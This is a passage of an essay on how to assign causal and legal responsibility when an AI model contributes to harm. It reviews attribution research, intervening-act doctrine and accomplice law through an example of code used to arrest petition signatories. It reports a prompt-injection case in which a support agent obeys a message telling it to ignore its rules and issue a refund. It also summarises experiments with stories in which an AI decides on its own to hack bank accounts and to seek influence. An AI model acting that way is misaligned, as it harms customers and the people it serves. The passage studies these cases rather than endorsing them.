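Several papers from 2026 apply these ideas to results produced jointly by multiple AI models or by many steps of one model. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) extends the Shapley value to cases that involve chance. In its example, two self-driving cars approach a snowy junction, neither brakes, and they crash. The first car would have failed to stop with probability 0.2 even if it had braked, and the second with probability 0.6.

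Mu and Najib calculate the risk of a crash when some cars do what they actually did and the others do their best to prevent it. The risk is 1 if neither car brakes, 0.6 if only the second does, 0.2 if only the first does, and 0.12 if both do. The first car's share is the average increase in risk from its not braking, taken over the cases where the second car brakes and where it doesn't: ½(0.6 − 0.12) + ½(1 − 0.2) = 0.64. The same method gives the second car 0.24. The two shares add up to 0.88. Mu and Najib assign the remaining 0.12, the risk that would have existed even if both cars had braked, to nobody.

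The first car has the larger share because it had the better chance of preventing the crash. Similarly, a developer whose refusal would almost certainly have ended the record-matching project would get a larger share than one whose refusal would probably have failed to stop it. Mu and Najib prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, and that a party that makes no difference gets nothing. But they work with small examples in which every probability is known, whereas nobody knows how likely this officer was to order arrests. They also say they are not formalising moral responsibility.

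Sometimes we can estimate the probabilities by running the system again. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) does this for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks in many steps using tools such as a payments system. In one example, a customer-support agent reads a message with an instruction to ignore its rules and pay a full refund. It looks up the order, decides to refund it, issues the refund and writes a confirmation. The step to fix is the decision, since issuing the refund only carried it out.

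The method starts from a recording of the run. It keeps everything before a chosen step unchanged, has the same model make that step's decision again, and lets the run continue to the end. Repeating this many times shows how often the bad outcome still occurs. Redoing an early step also redoes all the later ones, so even an irrelevant early step can seem to matter. Shah therefore looks for the last step at which a new decision still makes a statistically clear difference. For failures that two steps cause only in combination, the method estimates Shapley values from random orderings of the steps.

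Shah tested the method on small artificial systems with known causes. In a system with three steps, it correctly identified the middle one as the cause. In another, the failure occurred only when two steps both went wrong. The method estimated their shares at 0.44 and 0.45, and the share of an irrelevant third step at about 0. The shares added up to 0.909, close to the true total of 0.91. These results are good, but the cases were easy because the demonstrations used imitation tools with no effects on the outside world. The alternative is to have a language model read the transcript and name the faulty step. On a 2025 benchmark, the best method of this kind named the right step only about 14% of the time.

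Rerunning the model's decision could be misleading in the record-matching example. If the model writes the code every time it receives this request, rerunning the decision never changes the outcome, so the measured effect is zero even if the code was necessary for the harm. Shah's software can also force a different action at a given step. In this case, we would want to force the model to refuse or to ask what the lists were for.

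Running a system many times takes a lot of computation. In *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026) avoid this by calculating shares from a single recording of a team of language models. For each point the team's final answer earned, another language model traces which earlier statements supported it and which team member produced them. The method then finds the smallest groups of members that would have been enough to earn the point and divides it among the members by Shapley value. If one member finds a key fact, a second rewords it, and a third uses the original wording in the answer, the first and third get half each and the second gets nothing.

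On 50 medical questions with three-member teams, Jiang and colleagues compared these shares with exact Shapley values, calculated by scoring every possible subset of the team. The rank correlation was 0.814, where 1 is perfect agreement, and the method needed 85.7% fewer calls to a model. Removing one member at a time gave a correlation of only 0.575. When two members duplicate each other's work, removing either one changes little, which is the same problem the but-for test has with the two fires. The new method made mistakes in similar cases, sometimes missing that either of two members would have been enough. An investigator should therefore be careful when using it in cases like the two modules.

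In a second experiment, on four more complicated workflows, they inserted errors into each member's work and measured how much the score fell. For medium and strong errors, the pattern of falls matched the shares well, with an average correlation of 0.868. But some members that contributed little to the answer could still ruin it with an error. The matching code could likewise be a small part of the contractor's product and still send the police to the wrong house.

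These studies divide responsibility among the parts of an AI system. None includes anyone like the contractor or the officer, so we cannot yet use them to determine the model's share in a harm that people also helped cause.

### What the numbers depend on

We cannot assign a share of the cause to a factor we have not listed. In Halpern's example, if no variable records whether Sam smoked, we cannot conclude that smoking caused his lung cancer.

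Sharma (2026), in *CausalLoss-Fin*, used simulated payment systems to measure the effect of leaving a cause off the list of possible causes. A program decides how to handle a customer's payment, but the message confirming the payment sometimes arrives late or never, and the merchant loses money. Sharma built 545 episodes with known causes, and in 365 of them the cause was a problem with the messages. A method that could vary only the program's decisions attributed all $114,383.40 lost in those 365 episodes to the program. In the main set of simulations, correcting the decisions it identified recovered none of the money lost to message faults. Sharma tested simple rule-based programs rather than language models, so we can infer little about real AI agents from the dollar amounts. But the error would affect any method that left message faults off its list.

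An investigator who has the model's logs and the contractor's files, but nothing from the agency, similarly leaves out the officer and the guards, so the model and the contractor appear to have caused all of the harm between them.

A longer list can distort the figures too. Suppose the beatings had five necessary causes, one of which was the model's code. Each has a Shapley value of 1/5. If we then split the agency's use of the product into two steps, loading the petition and loading the register, there are six necessary causes and the model's share falls to 1/6, even though the events are the same. The degree of responsibility stays at 1 in this case, but it can depend on the choice of variables in other cases, as the example of Suzy shows.

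Whether the model's code made a difference also depends on how the outcome is described. Suppose the police arrested 300 signatories, and a simple search for identical spellings would have found 200 of them. Without the code, the police would still have arrested some of the signatories, but not all 300. It seems better to ask whether each person would have been arrested without the code. The code was decisive for a woman whose name the register spells differently.

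The replay methods also require us to repeat the original events. We cannot rerun the officer's decision, and we may not be able to reproduce the model's output. Shah notes that commercial models can give different answers to the same input even at settings meant to remove randomness, whereas a model running on one's own computer with a fixed random seed can repeat a run exactly. A year after the contractor's request, the developer may also have withdrawn that version of the model, and the contractor may have kept the code but not the conversation that produced it.

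Even with a complete record, the calculation may take too long. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, reports that fully computing degrees of responsibility is impractical for all but very small systems, though looking only for the most influential causes is manageable. In Sharma's simulations, computing Shapley values took about 280 replays per episode. If we only want to know what to fix, it is enough to find the smallest set of faults whose repair would remove the loss, which took 2.3 replays per episode.

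### Whether causation comes in degrees

Some philosophers think all such measures are misguided, because something is either a cause or it isn't. Sartorio, in *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees*, gives the example of a bean dish. Black beans make up most of it, but any other beans would have done. The recipe uses only a little cilantro, but no other herb could replace it. The beans are closer to being sufficient for the dish, and the cilantro is closer to being necessary. Sartorio argues that there is no principled way to decide which contributed more, and that the question therefore makes no sense. *More of a Cause?* (2019), the article she summarises, calls the appearance of degrees an illusion.

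The same conflict can arise between the model's code and the officer's order. With two modules in the product, the arrests required the order but not the model's code. But suppose the agency had decided months earlier to arrest everyone it could find, and any officer on duty would have signed the order. Then the order was a formality, and working code came closer to guaranteeing the arrests.

Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025), in *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, take a similar view and use co-authorship as an example. One author had the idea but did almost no work, another spent the most hours on tasks that anyone could have done, and a third wrote most of the words. Baron and colleagues say there is no sensible answer to which author was the biggest cause. Each fact matters for a different purpose, such as deciding whom to thank or who should do the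 revisions.

They accept that responsibility comes in degrees, but they think we can base it directly on other things that come in degrees. One is the amount of harm a person caused, which is different from how much of a cause the person was. If one director's actions lose a company a million dollars and another's lose it a hundred thousand, the first caused more harm. Another is negligence, so we may still hold the second director more responsible if that director was far more careless.

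Illari, Lagnado and Kleinberg (2026), in *Degrees of Token Causality*, reply that people readily and consistently judge causes by degree. In experiments about team contests, participants rated how much each member had caused the team's result. In a cooking contest where one high score was enough, they gave a successful cook a lower rating if two others had also scored highly. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted these ratings closely. In another study, some people were completely confident that something was a weak cause, so the ratings did not just reflect uncertainty.

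This is good evidence about how people think, but their judgments do not always match the degree of responsibility. If winning a prize requires both a six on a die and heads on a coin, people rate the six as more of a cause because it is less likely, even though both have a degree of responsibility of 1. A jury might similarly give more weight to the use of an AI model if that seemed unusual, and less once it had become routine.

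Illari and colleagues also argue that we don't need a single correct measure. Nutritionists disagree about how to score a diet, but their scores still help people decide what to eat. That seems right if the aim is to prevent the next harm, because a rough ranking can show where to intervene. But Illari and colleagues agree with Sartorio and with Baron and colleagues that degrees of causation cannot determine degrees of moral responsibility.

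In the record-matching example, the facts behind the figures are therefore more useful than any percentage. An investigator could report that the police would not have found 100 of the 300 people without matching code of this kind, that a programmer had supplied a second module that worked equally well, and that the model's replies included no question about what the lists were for. Saying only that the model was one-sixth responsible would leave out these facts.

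## When a later person's choice comes between

The model's code was a cause of the beatings, but several people made decisions after the model wrote it. The contractor decided to sell the product, the officer to order arrests, and the guards to hit their prisoners. Lawyers call a later decision an intervening act if it cuts or weakens the link between an earlier contribution and the harm. The developer's lawyers would surely argue that all three decisions do this.

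### Hart and Honoré's principle

H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, whose book *Causation in the Law* also inspired the NESS test, noticed that people rarely call every necessary condition of an event its cause. People pick out something abnormal, such as a lightning strike, or a free and deliberate human act. Hart and Honoré drew from this the principle that if someone freely and knowingly exploits a situation another person created, and intends the result, the later act is the cause of that result and the earlier act becomes part of the background.

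*Commonsense Causation in the Law* (Summers, 2018) discusses Hart and Honoré's example of a forest fire. A man throws a lit cigarette into some bracken. The flames are about to die out when a second man, acting on his own, pours petrol on them, and the forest burns down. Hart and Honoré say that the second man caused the forest's destruction. If a light breeze had revived the flames instead, they would trace the destruction to the first man. The cigarette was necessary in both versions, so only the second man's choice can explain the difference. When psychologists later tested the example, participants gave a person who fanned the flames more causal importance than a wind that did the same.

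English criminal courts have applied the principle to drug deaths. PastPaperHero's *novus actus interveniens*, a set of student notes, summarises *R v Kennedy* (2007), in which a man prepared a syringe of heroin for another man, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords overturned the supplier's manslaughter conviction because the dead man had made a voluntary and informed choice.

Honoré defended the principle by pointing out that it applies to credit as well as blame. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law* gives the example of a student who passes an exam. Her parents, her teachers, her doctor and whoever paid her grant all made this possible. If later choices did not limit responsibility, the success would be as much theirs as hers. By the same reasoning, responsibility for the beatings belongs to the guards.

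This explains why we want some limit, but it is less clear why a later choice should reduce an earlier contribution. In a case from John Gardner's *Causation in the Law*, a man who has been stabbed drowns when a bridge collapses under his ambulance. Any explanation of his death has to mention the bridge, but he was on it because he had been stabbed. Gardner suggests that the limit partly reflects which risks a person ought to bear. We bear more of the risk of what others do when we give them a reason to do it than when we give them only an opportunity.

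That distinction fits the record-matching example well. The code gave the officer an opportunity, and he already had his reasons. If the contractor had urged the agency to use its product against government critics, the contractor would have supplied some of the reasons too.

### When a later choice does not break the chain

The current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, by Michael Moore, lists the conditions under which British and American courts treat a later act as breaking the chain. The later person must:

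- act after the earlier contributor, in a way that matters causally to the harm;
- have a motive that the earlier contributor did not supply;
- be seriously at fault, usually by intending the harm and sometimes by recklessness, but not by mere carelessness;
- act voluntarily, and not because of threats, natural necessity or a legal duty;
- be a responsible agent, which excludes young children, the insane and the very drunk.

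The guards meet all of these conditions if nobody forced them to beat anyone. The officer may not meet them. If a statute required him to arrest everyone on the agency's list, his order would not break the chain of causation. The guards' decision would still come between the code and the beatings, but not between the code and the arrests.

There is an exception when the later person was deceived, because he does not know what he is doing in the relevant sense. Gardner says the law treats someone who harms a victim through a deceived, drugged or hypnotised person much like someone who uses a spring-gun. If the contractor had falsely told the police that the people on the list were kidnappers, he could not use the officer's order as a defence.

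An honest mistake can have a similar effect. Suppose the model's code confuses a signatory with another woman of the same name, and a police officer orders the wrong woman's arrest. The officer chose freely, but he did not know she had signed nothing. On Hart and Honoré's principle, his order is a much weaker reason to excuse the model that wrote the faulty code.

The other main exception applies to people whose job was to prevent the later act. A security guard who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't avoid responsibility by pointing to the burglar's free choice, because he was there to keep burglars out. Gardner discusses *Dorset Yacht Company v Home Office* (1970), in which young offenders in the charge of a government department vandalised some yachts. The vandalism was deliberate but predictable, and the department was held responsible under civil law. A criminal court would normally have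 treated the department as an accomplice at most, since an accomplice can be liable even though someone else freely chose to commit the crime.

### Foreseeability and the risk that made the conduct careless

In American law, proximate cause is the question of how far responsibility extends along a chain of causes. Intervening acts are one part of it, and two other tests depend on what the contributor could have expected.

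Under the foreseeability test, people are responsible only for harm they could have foreseen when they acted. Moore objects that the test often repeats a question the court has already answered, since anyone who was negligent must have overlooked a foreseeable harm. The test adds something only if the harm that occurred differed from the one the person should have foreseen.

The harm-within-the-risk test addresses that difference. We identify the danger that made the conduct careless, then check whether the actual harm was an instance of it. In Moore's example, someone drops a can of nitroglycerin, which is careless because the can might explode. If it instead cuts a man's toe and he bleeds to death, his death falls outside the risk.

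The result of the harm-within-the-risk test does not depend on how the harm came about. Moore imagines a man who plants a bomb by a prison wall to free some inmates, knowing that the blast will kill the guard on the other side. He lights the fuse and leaves, and the fuse goes out. A stranger relights it for the pleasure of seeing an explosion, and the guard dies. The death is the harm the bomber foresaw, so it falls within the risk, but under the doctrine of intervening acts he did not legally cause it.

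The tests give these results for four versions of the record-matching example:

| Conduct and harm | Does a free later choice break the chain? | Was the harm foreseeable? | Was it within the risk that made the conduct careless? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contractor sells without checking the agency's record, and guards beat a signatory | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The model writes sound code, knowing only the format of the lists, and guards beat a signatory | Yes | Hardly | The model was not careless |
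| The model's code carelessly mishandles birth dates, and guards beat a signatory it matched correctly | Yes | Hardly | No, the risk was of wrong matches |
| The model's code carelessly mishandles birth dates, and police arrest the wrong woman | Probably not | A wrong match was; an arrest perhaps not | Arguably yes |

The tests disagree in the first row. Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the contractor's causal responsibility ends with the officer's order, or at the latest when the guards strike, while the other two tests leave the contractor responsible. The risk test seems to give the better answer. The reason to check a customer like this one is that it might freely choose to persecute people, and it would be odd if the choice that made the check necessary also excused the contractor for skipping it. Hart and Honoré can reach the same result through their exception for people with a duty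 to guard against the later act, but only if the contractor had such a duty.

In the second row, the model comes out well on every test, but that result does not depend on the officer's choice. A model with no reason to suspect anything was not careless, and would not have been even if the harm had been accidental.

The risk test also has a weakness, because its answer depends on how we describe the risk. In an example from the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, someone wrongfully blocks a footpath, so a walker has to take a more dangerous route beside a canal. If she falls in, her injury is plainly within the risk. If a passer-by throws her in, it is within the risk of "ending up in the canal" but perhaps not of "slipping". The last row of the table has the same problem. A wrong match might lead to the wrong treatment in a hospital, or to a wrongful arrest in a police database.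 These are the same kind of harm if the risk is "mistaking one person for another", but different kinds if the risk is "giving a patient the wrong drug".

### Doing, allowing and enabling harm

Philosophers draw a related distinction, which does not depend on legal rules, between doing, allowing and enabling harm. A man who holds a swimmer under water until she drowns does harm. A passer-by who could easily save her but walks on allows harm. Someone who holds back a lifeguard about to rescue her enables harm, because he removes something that would have stopped it. Moore reports that courts often treat a person who holds back a rescuer as a cause of the death, but treat some other cases of removing a protection like failures to help, for which people are usually not liable.

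Someone who writes a tool that leads to harm has acted, so they have either done the harm or enabled it, rather than allowed it. Which one depends on how the tool leads to the harm. Byrne describes Annie, who sabotages the lintel above Ben's front door. When Ben comes home and opens the door, the lintel falls and breaks his leg. Annie has broken his leg, although she was not there and Ben made the lintel fall himself. Similarly, if a nurse opens a program that secretly wipes a hospital's patient records, the nurse makes no harmful choice, and whoever wrote the program has done the harm.

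The record-matching code is different because it hurts nobody until someone decides to use its results against people. It enables harm in the broad sense of supplying a means. It may also do so in the narrower sense of removing a protection, since inconsistent spellings and swapped dates kept some signatories hidden before the agency had the product. The model's role would be closer to doing harm if it worked as an agent inside the agency, chose whom to arrest and sent the orders itself.

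The distinction matters only if enabling harm is less bad than doing it, and some cases suggest that it isn't. A man who holds back a lifeguard because he wants his rival to drown seems as bad as one who pushes the rival under. Gardner notes that when a gang boss pays for a killing, the law treats the boss as an accomplice and the gunman as the principal, whichever of them is more culpable. Calling someone an enabler therefore describes their place in the causal chain but doesn't settle how bad their conduct was.

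This objection succeeds against the view that enabling is always a lesser wrong. But the man and the gang boss both want the victim dead, while most enablers don't want anyone harmed. An electricity company enables the crimes that people commit using its power. If we judged the company as we judge the criminals, it could not supply anyone. The distinction therefore seems to matter most when the helper does not share the wrongdoer's aim and gives the same help to many people who use it well. Some developers' rules for their models likewise treat harm that a model facilitates as less serious than harm it does directly.

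### When a human approval is a free and informed choice

In many systems built on AI, a person has to approve each result before anything happens. The agency might have an analyst click "confirm" on every match. If the approval is a free and informed choice, it may count as an intervening act. If it is a formality, the link between the code and the arrest is about as strong as it would be without the analyst. Three facts help to tell the difference.

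The first is the time available for each decision. Suppose the product proposes 400 matches and the analyst has four hours to confirm them, or 36 seconds each. If a proper check of birth dates and former addresses takes five minutes, checking all 400 would take more than 33 hours. Some matches are obvious, so the time available should be compared with the time a competent person would need rather than with a fixed minimum.

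The analyst also needs access to the underlying data. If the screen shows only a name, a score of 94% and a button, she can't discover that the register lists two women with that name, however much time she has. She needs to see both entries and the evidence the code used for the match.

Finally, she must have real power to refuse, which takes more than a "reject" button on the screen. An investigator would want to know whether a rejection actually takes the person off the list, whether a supervisor can reverse it, and what happens to analysts who reject a lot of matches. If the records show that she confirmed all 400 matches, and a later audit found 20 plain mistakes among them, she was probably not exercising much judgement. But an investigator could not tell from these figures alone whether she was careless or under pressure.

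An analyst without time, data or power can become a "liability sink" when the police arrest the wrong woman. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. In her comparison, an operator with little control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In the record-matching example, the manager who allowed 36 seconds per match made a freer choice than the analyst did.

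We also have to ask what the person was deciding. An officer who signs 300 arrest orders in ten minutes has not made an informed choice about whether each identification is correct. He has still chosen to arrest people for signing a petition, which takes only a moment to understand. His haste may make his approval count for less when the police arrest the wrong woman, but not when they arrest someone who did sign. The same questions apply to officers who approve military targets, as in the strikes on Iran in 2026.

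### How people assign causality to AI

People's intuitions about these cases matter because jurors, journalists and voters rely on them. Carro and Lagnado recruited 689 people in Britain and the United States for five online experiments, published in March 2026 in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*. Participants read a story in which someone hacks hundreds of bank accounts after a user called Henry Brown has an exchange with a widely used, multipurpose AI. They rated each party from 0 to 100 for causality, blame and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the outcome would have been without each party.

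The stories differed in whether Brown or the AI chose the goal and the means. In the misuse version, Brown tells the AI to make money by breaking into the accounts, and it does. In a second version, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides on its own to hack. In a third, Brown only mentions his political ambitions, and the AI sets its own goal of gaining influence and hacks the bank to pay for it. The last two are cases of misalignment, in which an AI pursues something its user did not ask for. In another experiment, the AI gave the instruction and Brown did the hacking.

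| Story | Causality rating, Brown | Causality rating, AI |
|---|---|---|
| Brown orders the hacking, AI does it | 82 | 62 |
| Brown asks for money, AI decides to hack | 51 | 80 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 |
| AI orders the hacking, Brown does it | 84 | 56 |
| AI asks for money, Brown decides to hack | 93 | 27 |

Blame ratings followed the same pattern. In the misuse story, Brown scored 87 and the AI 47. When the AI decided to hack, Brown scored 50 and the AI 74. More freedom beyond that point made no clear difference, since the second and third stories produced almost the same ratings.

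These results mostly agree with Hart and Honoré. When one party gave a vague instruction and the other chose a criminal way to carry it out, participants saw the one who chose as the main cause. When Brown ordered the hacking, they saw him as more of a cause than the AI, although the AI acted last. Carro and Lagnado suggest that participants thought the AI had little freedom to refuse. In an earlier study with two humans, participants generally saw the one who carried out the instruction as the main cause.

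The AI does the hacking itself in three of the five stories, so they are poor guides to the record-matching example. The last story is the closest, because the AI contributes early and a human then freely decides to commit the crime. Participants gave the AI its lowest rating, 27, in that story. But the AI supplied only a vague instruction, and participants might have rated it higher if it had written software that the crime required.

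A further experiment added the developer. In its misuse version, the developer had found in testing that the AI could identify banking systems and suggest ways to attack them, but released it anyway to beat competitors. Participants still saw the developer as a cause of the harm despite Brown's malicious use, rating causality at 86 for Brown, 78 for the developer and 54 for the AI. The difference between Brown and the developer was not statistically significant, and participants rated the developer as better able than Brown to foresee the harm, by 81 to 71.

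In the other version, the AI chose to hack and the developer had not tested it properly. Brown's causality rating was about 38, compared with 51 in the story without a developer, even though this version included new information against him. He had gone shopping and left the AI unsupervised, when the developer expected users to watch it continuously.

The ratings also changed when Carro and Lagnado described the AI as a language model that planned the hacking and a separate tool that carried it out. In the vague-request story, Brown's rating was then 25, about half of what it had been, even though he made the same request in both versions.

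### How far intuitions should guide a verdict

Summers gives a good reason to take such findings seriously. Judges often say they decide questions of legal causation by common sense, so evidence about how ordinary people think may help explain judges' decisions, though explaining a decision is different from justifying it. Hart and Honoré themselves allowed that once we understand common-sense ideas of causation, we might not want them to dominate our legal judgements. Moore goes further and finds it implausible that responsibility should depend on popular views about what causation is.

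Judgements about causation can also lead a court to count the same fault twice. Summers describes an experiment in which a professor and an administrative assistant each take a pen from a receptionist's desk, and she later has none left to take an important message. Both usually take pens, but only the assistant is allowed to. On a scale from −3 to 3, participants gave the professor 2.2 for causing the problem and the assistant −1.2. Their judgement about causation already took the broken rule into account. If a court used such a judgement as independent evidence that the professor was responsible, and then added his breach of the rule, it would punish him twice for the same breach.

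Carro and Lagnado present their work as a description of how people judge, and note that they tested only people in two rich countries, with invented stories. We should probably keep the intuitions that have a reason behind them and discount the rest. We can defend the judgement that the person who freely chose the crime matters most, but not the judgement that Brown matters half as much when someone describes the software in two parts. A lawyer for the agency could exploit the second judgement by describing the product to a jury as a model, a matching module and a search tool.

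## What the law requires of an accomplice

Under Hart and Honoré's principle, the guards caused the beatings because they freely chose to carry them out, and any help they received counts only as a background condition. By the same principle, a man who hands a friend a loaded gun, knowing that the friend is about to shoot a neighbour, would not be liable for the shooting. Few people would accept that, and criminal law avoids it with separate rules for accomplices. An accomplice is guilty because he deliberately helped or encouraged someone else's crime, so a prosecutor does not have to prove that he caused it.

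The accomplice's guilt still depends on the principal wrongdoer's crime. If the guards beat nobody, the contractor cannot be an accomplice to a beating, even if it hoped for one. Some countries have separate offences for helping with a crime that is never committed. If the crime does happen, the accomplice is usually guilty of the same offence as the person who committed it.

Under US federal law, an accomplice must do something that furthers the offence and must intend to make the offence easier to commit, as Justice Elena Kagan (2025) states in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos*. Civil courts use roughly similar rules when a victim sues a helper for damages.

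The U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (2026) illustrates the difference between helping and causing. A federal statute allows victims to sue anyone who "subjects" them to torture. The Court read "subjects" as requiring a causal connection between torturer and victim, and concluded that the word does not cover people who only aid torture. Aiding includes many kinds of help from people "one (or more) steps removed from the torturer", which fairly describes the contractor.

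### How much help is enough

An accomplice's help can be small, and it need not be a but-for cause of the crime. In an 1894 Alabama case, several brothers set out to kill a man named Ross, and one of Ross's relatives telegraphed him a warning. Judge Tally, who was on the brothers' side, messaged the telegraph operator, asking him not to deliver the warning. The brothers killed Ross. The court said it was enough that Tally had made the killing easier, even if Ross would have died anyway.

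The UK Supreme Court said in *R v Jogee* (2016) that a prosecutor who has proved assistance need not prove that it affected the outcome. The *Model Penal Code* goes further and treats even an unsuccessful attempt to help as enough, provided the other person commits the crime.

The programmer who was ready to write the matching code therefore makes no difference here. Because he was ready, the model's code was not a but-for cause of the beatings, but the agency still used that code, and the code helped it.

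Civil courts also require the help to be substantial. The leading American test comes from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983). According to *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, by the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, a serial burglar killed a man during a break-in, and the victim's estate successfully sued the burglar's live-in partner, who had done secretarial work and kept records for his criminal business. For a helper to be liable, the court required that the person helped committed a wrong that injured someone, that the helper was generally aware of playing a part in something illegal, and that the helper knowingly gave substantial help.

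The U.S. Supreme Court's *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023) sets out the six factors that the *Halberstam* court used to decide whether help was substantial. The model's code would fare as follows:

- Nature of the wrongful act: an agency that can't find the people it wants to arrest needs addresses above all, so matching code is important help.
- Amount of help: the code was one component of a larger product, though an essential one.
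- Presence at the time of the wrong: none.
- Relationship with the wrongdoer: none, since only the contractor dealt with the model.
- State of mind: the contractor had described the format of the lists and nothing else.
- Duration: a single piece of work, long before the arrests.

Most of these favour the developer, but courts do not simply count them. The law firm Mayer Brown (2023) explains that courts consider the requirements of knowledge and substantial help together. A court needs stronger evidence of a guilty mind if the help was slight, and may infer one more readily if the help was direct and extraordinary.

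In *Halberstam*, the burglar's partner was held liable for a killing she did not help commit. A civil accomplice can be liable for other reasonably foreseeable acts connected with the wrong she helped. A contractor that knowingly assisted unlawful arrests might therefore have to pay damages for the beatings as well.

### Knowing about the crime or wanting it

Most disputes are about the second element. Suppose the contractor wants only its fee, but the agency has told it that the guards beat everyone they detain. In the *Model Penal Code*'s terms, the contractor has knowledge without purpose, and legal systems disagree about whether that makes it an accomplice.

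American courts have mostly required an accomplice to act with the purpose of bringing about the crime. In *United States v. Peoni* (1938), Peoni sold counterfeit notes to a second man, who sold them to a third, and all three knew the notes were counterfeit. Judge Learned Hand held that Peoni was not an accomplice to the third man's possession of them. An accomplice has to take part in a crime "as in something that he wishes to bring about", and Peoni had no interest in where the notes went after he sold them.

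Two years later, in *United States v. Falcone*, Hand applied similar reasoning to businesses that had sold sugar, yeast and cans to illegal distillers and were charged with conspiracy rather than aiding. Hand said that a seller who knows the buyer will use the goods for a crime does not join that crime unless he also promotes it and makes it his own. The Supreme Court upheld the result on the narrower ground that the evidence did not show the suppliers knew of any conspiracy.

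In *Direct Sales Co. v. United States* (1943), by contrast, the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a mail-order pharmacy. As Kagan recounts, the pharmacy sold a small-town doctor 5,000 to 6,000 half-grain morphine tablets every month, when the average doctor needed no more than 400 quarter-grain tablets a year, so he was buying at least 300 times as much morphine. The pharmacy gave him discounts on his largest orders and used high-pressure sales methods, even though the Bureau of Narcotics had warned it that lawbreaking doctors were using it as a source. A supplier's purpose can thus be inferred from its knowledge and conduct together.

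Section 2.06 of the *Model Penal Code* requires an accomplice to have "the purpose of promoting or facilitating" the offence. An early draft would have covered anyone who knowingly gave substantial help, but the American Law Institute, which publishes the Code, rejected that version after a debate in which Judge Learned Hand opposed it. The main argument for requiring purpose is that ordinary traders should not have to police their customers. The main argument against it is that someone who sells goods knowing they will be used to injure people has chosen his profit over their safety. New York has a sensible compromise, a lesser offence called criminal facilitation, which covers people who believe they are probably helping a criminal but do not share his aim.

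In *Rosemond v. United States* (2014), the Supreme Court came closer to treating knowledge as enough to make someone an accomplice. A marijuana sale had gone wrong, and one of the sellers had fired a gun. The Court held that a person who actively takes part in a crime, knowing everything that makes it a crime, intends that crime. But to be an accomplice to the gun offense, he must have learned about the gun while he could still walk away. By the same reasoning, the sale does not make a contractor an accomplice to the beatings if it first hears of them afterwards, but it risks becoming one if it then sends the agency an update.

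In a footnote in *Rosemond*, the Court left open the case most like the contractor's. It declined to decide whether a gun-shop owner is an accomplice if he sells a gun to a criminal, "knowing but not caring" how the buyer will use it.

In English law, a person can be an accomplice to a crime without wanting it to happen. In *National Coal Board v Gamble* (1959), a weighbridge clerk told a lorry driver that his load of coal was over the legal limit. The driver said he would risk it, and the clerk gave him the ticket he needed to leave. The court upheld the Coal Board's conviction for aiding the driver's offence, although the Board gained nothing from it. Mr Justice Devlin said that a man who deliberately sells a gun for use in a murder can be an accomplice even if he cares only about the money.

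*Jogee* left that principle in place. The case concerned a man who had encouraged a friend shortly before the friend stabbed someone to death. For three decades, courts had convicted people in his position of murder if they had foreseen that the other person might kill. The UK Supreme Court held that foresight is only evidence of intention, and that an accomplice must intend to assist or encourage the crime. But it also said that someone can intend to help without wanting the crime to happen. An arms supplier, for example, can intend to help a customer commit murder without caring whether the customer goes through with it.

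German law starts from a broader rule. In principle, a person can be guilty of aiding a crime if he thinks his help may contribute to it and accepts that possibility. This rule could make many shopkeepers and bank clerks guilty of a crime, so the courts restrict it for everyday or "neutral" acts. In a 2000 case about a bank employee who helped customers move money abroad anonymously, the Federal Court of Justice said that help loses its everyday character and is punishable if the customer's whole aim is to commit a crime and the helper knows it. A helper who merely thinks a crime is possible is normally not guilty, unless the risk was so high that he was in effect backing someone plainly inclined to commit it.

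Under Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that governs the International Criminal Court (ICC), a person who aids a crime, including by providing the means, is guilty if he does so "for the purpose of facilitating" it. The earlier tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda had generally required only knowledge. The Statute's wording has the same ambiguity that the English court dealt with in *Jogee*, because a helper can aim to make someone's task easier without wanting the result. In a 2016 case about bribed witnesses, ICC trial judges required purpose only for the act of helping. For the crime itself, it was enough that the helper knew it would happen in the ordinary course of events. Article 25(3)(d) also covers some people who knowingly contribute to a group's crime.

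### Services open to everyone

In 2017 a gunman acting for the Islamic State (ISIS) killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. One victim's family sued Facebook, Twitter and Google under an American statute that covers anyone who knowingly gives substantial help to an act of terrorism. The family alleged that ISIS had used the companies' platforms for years to recruit members and raise money. They also alleged that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS posts to the people most likely to be interested, and that the companies knew this and removed too little ISIS content.

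In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court unanimously rejected the claim. The companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, which satisfied the first two *Halberstam* requirements. But they had not knowingly and substantially helped with this attack. Nobody alleged that ISIS had planned it on their platforms or that they had given ISIS special treatment. Under the family's theory, the companies would be liable for every ISIS attack.

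The Court treated the algorithms as part of the platforms' infrastructure. It described them as "agnostic" about content because they matched posts of every kind with whoever was likely to view them. Justice Clarence Thomas (2023) wrote for the Court that the companies' only alleged acts were creating the platforms and setting up the algorithms. The other allegations were that they had failed to stop ISIS, which the Court called "passive nonfeasance". A failure to act rarely makes someone an accomplice unless they had a duty to act.

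Transnational Litigation Blog's *Are Social Media Algorithms “Passive Nonfeasance”?* argues that this was a mistake. A platform would eventually stop working if the company didn't maintain and update it, so hosting and recommending posts are continuing acts. The article compares this to a California case about life support, in which the court likened each pulse of a respirator to an injection given by hand. It also warns that if courts treat automated work as inaction, companies could use AI to avoid liability for acts they would be liable for if their employees did them.

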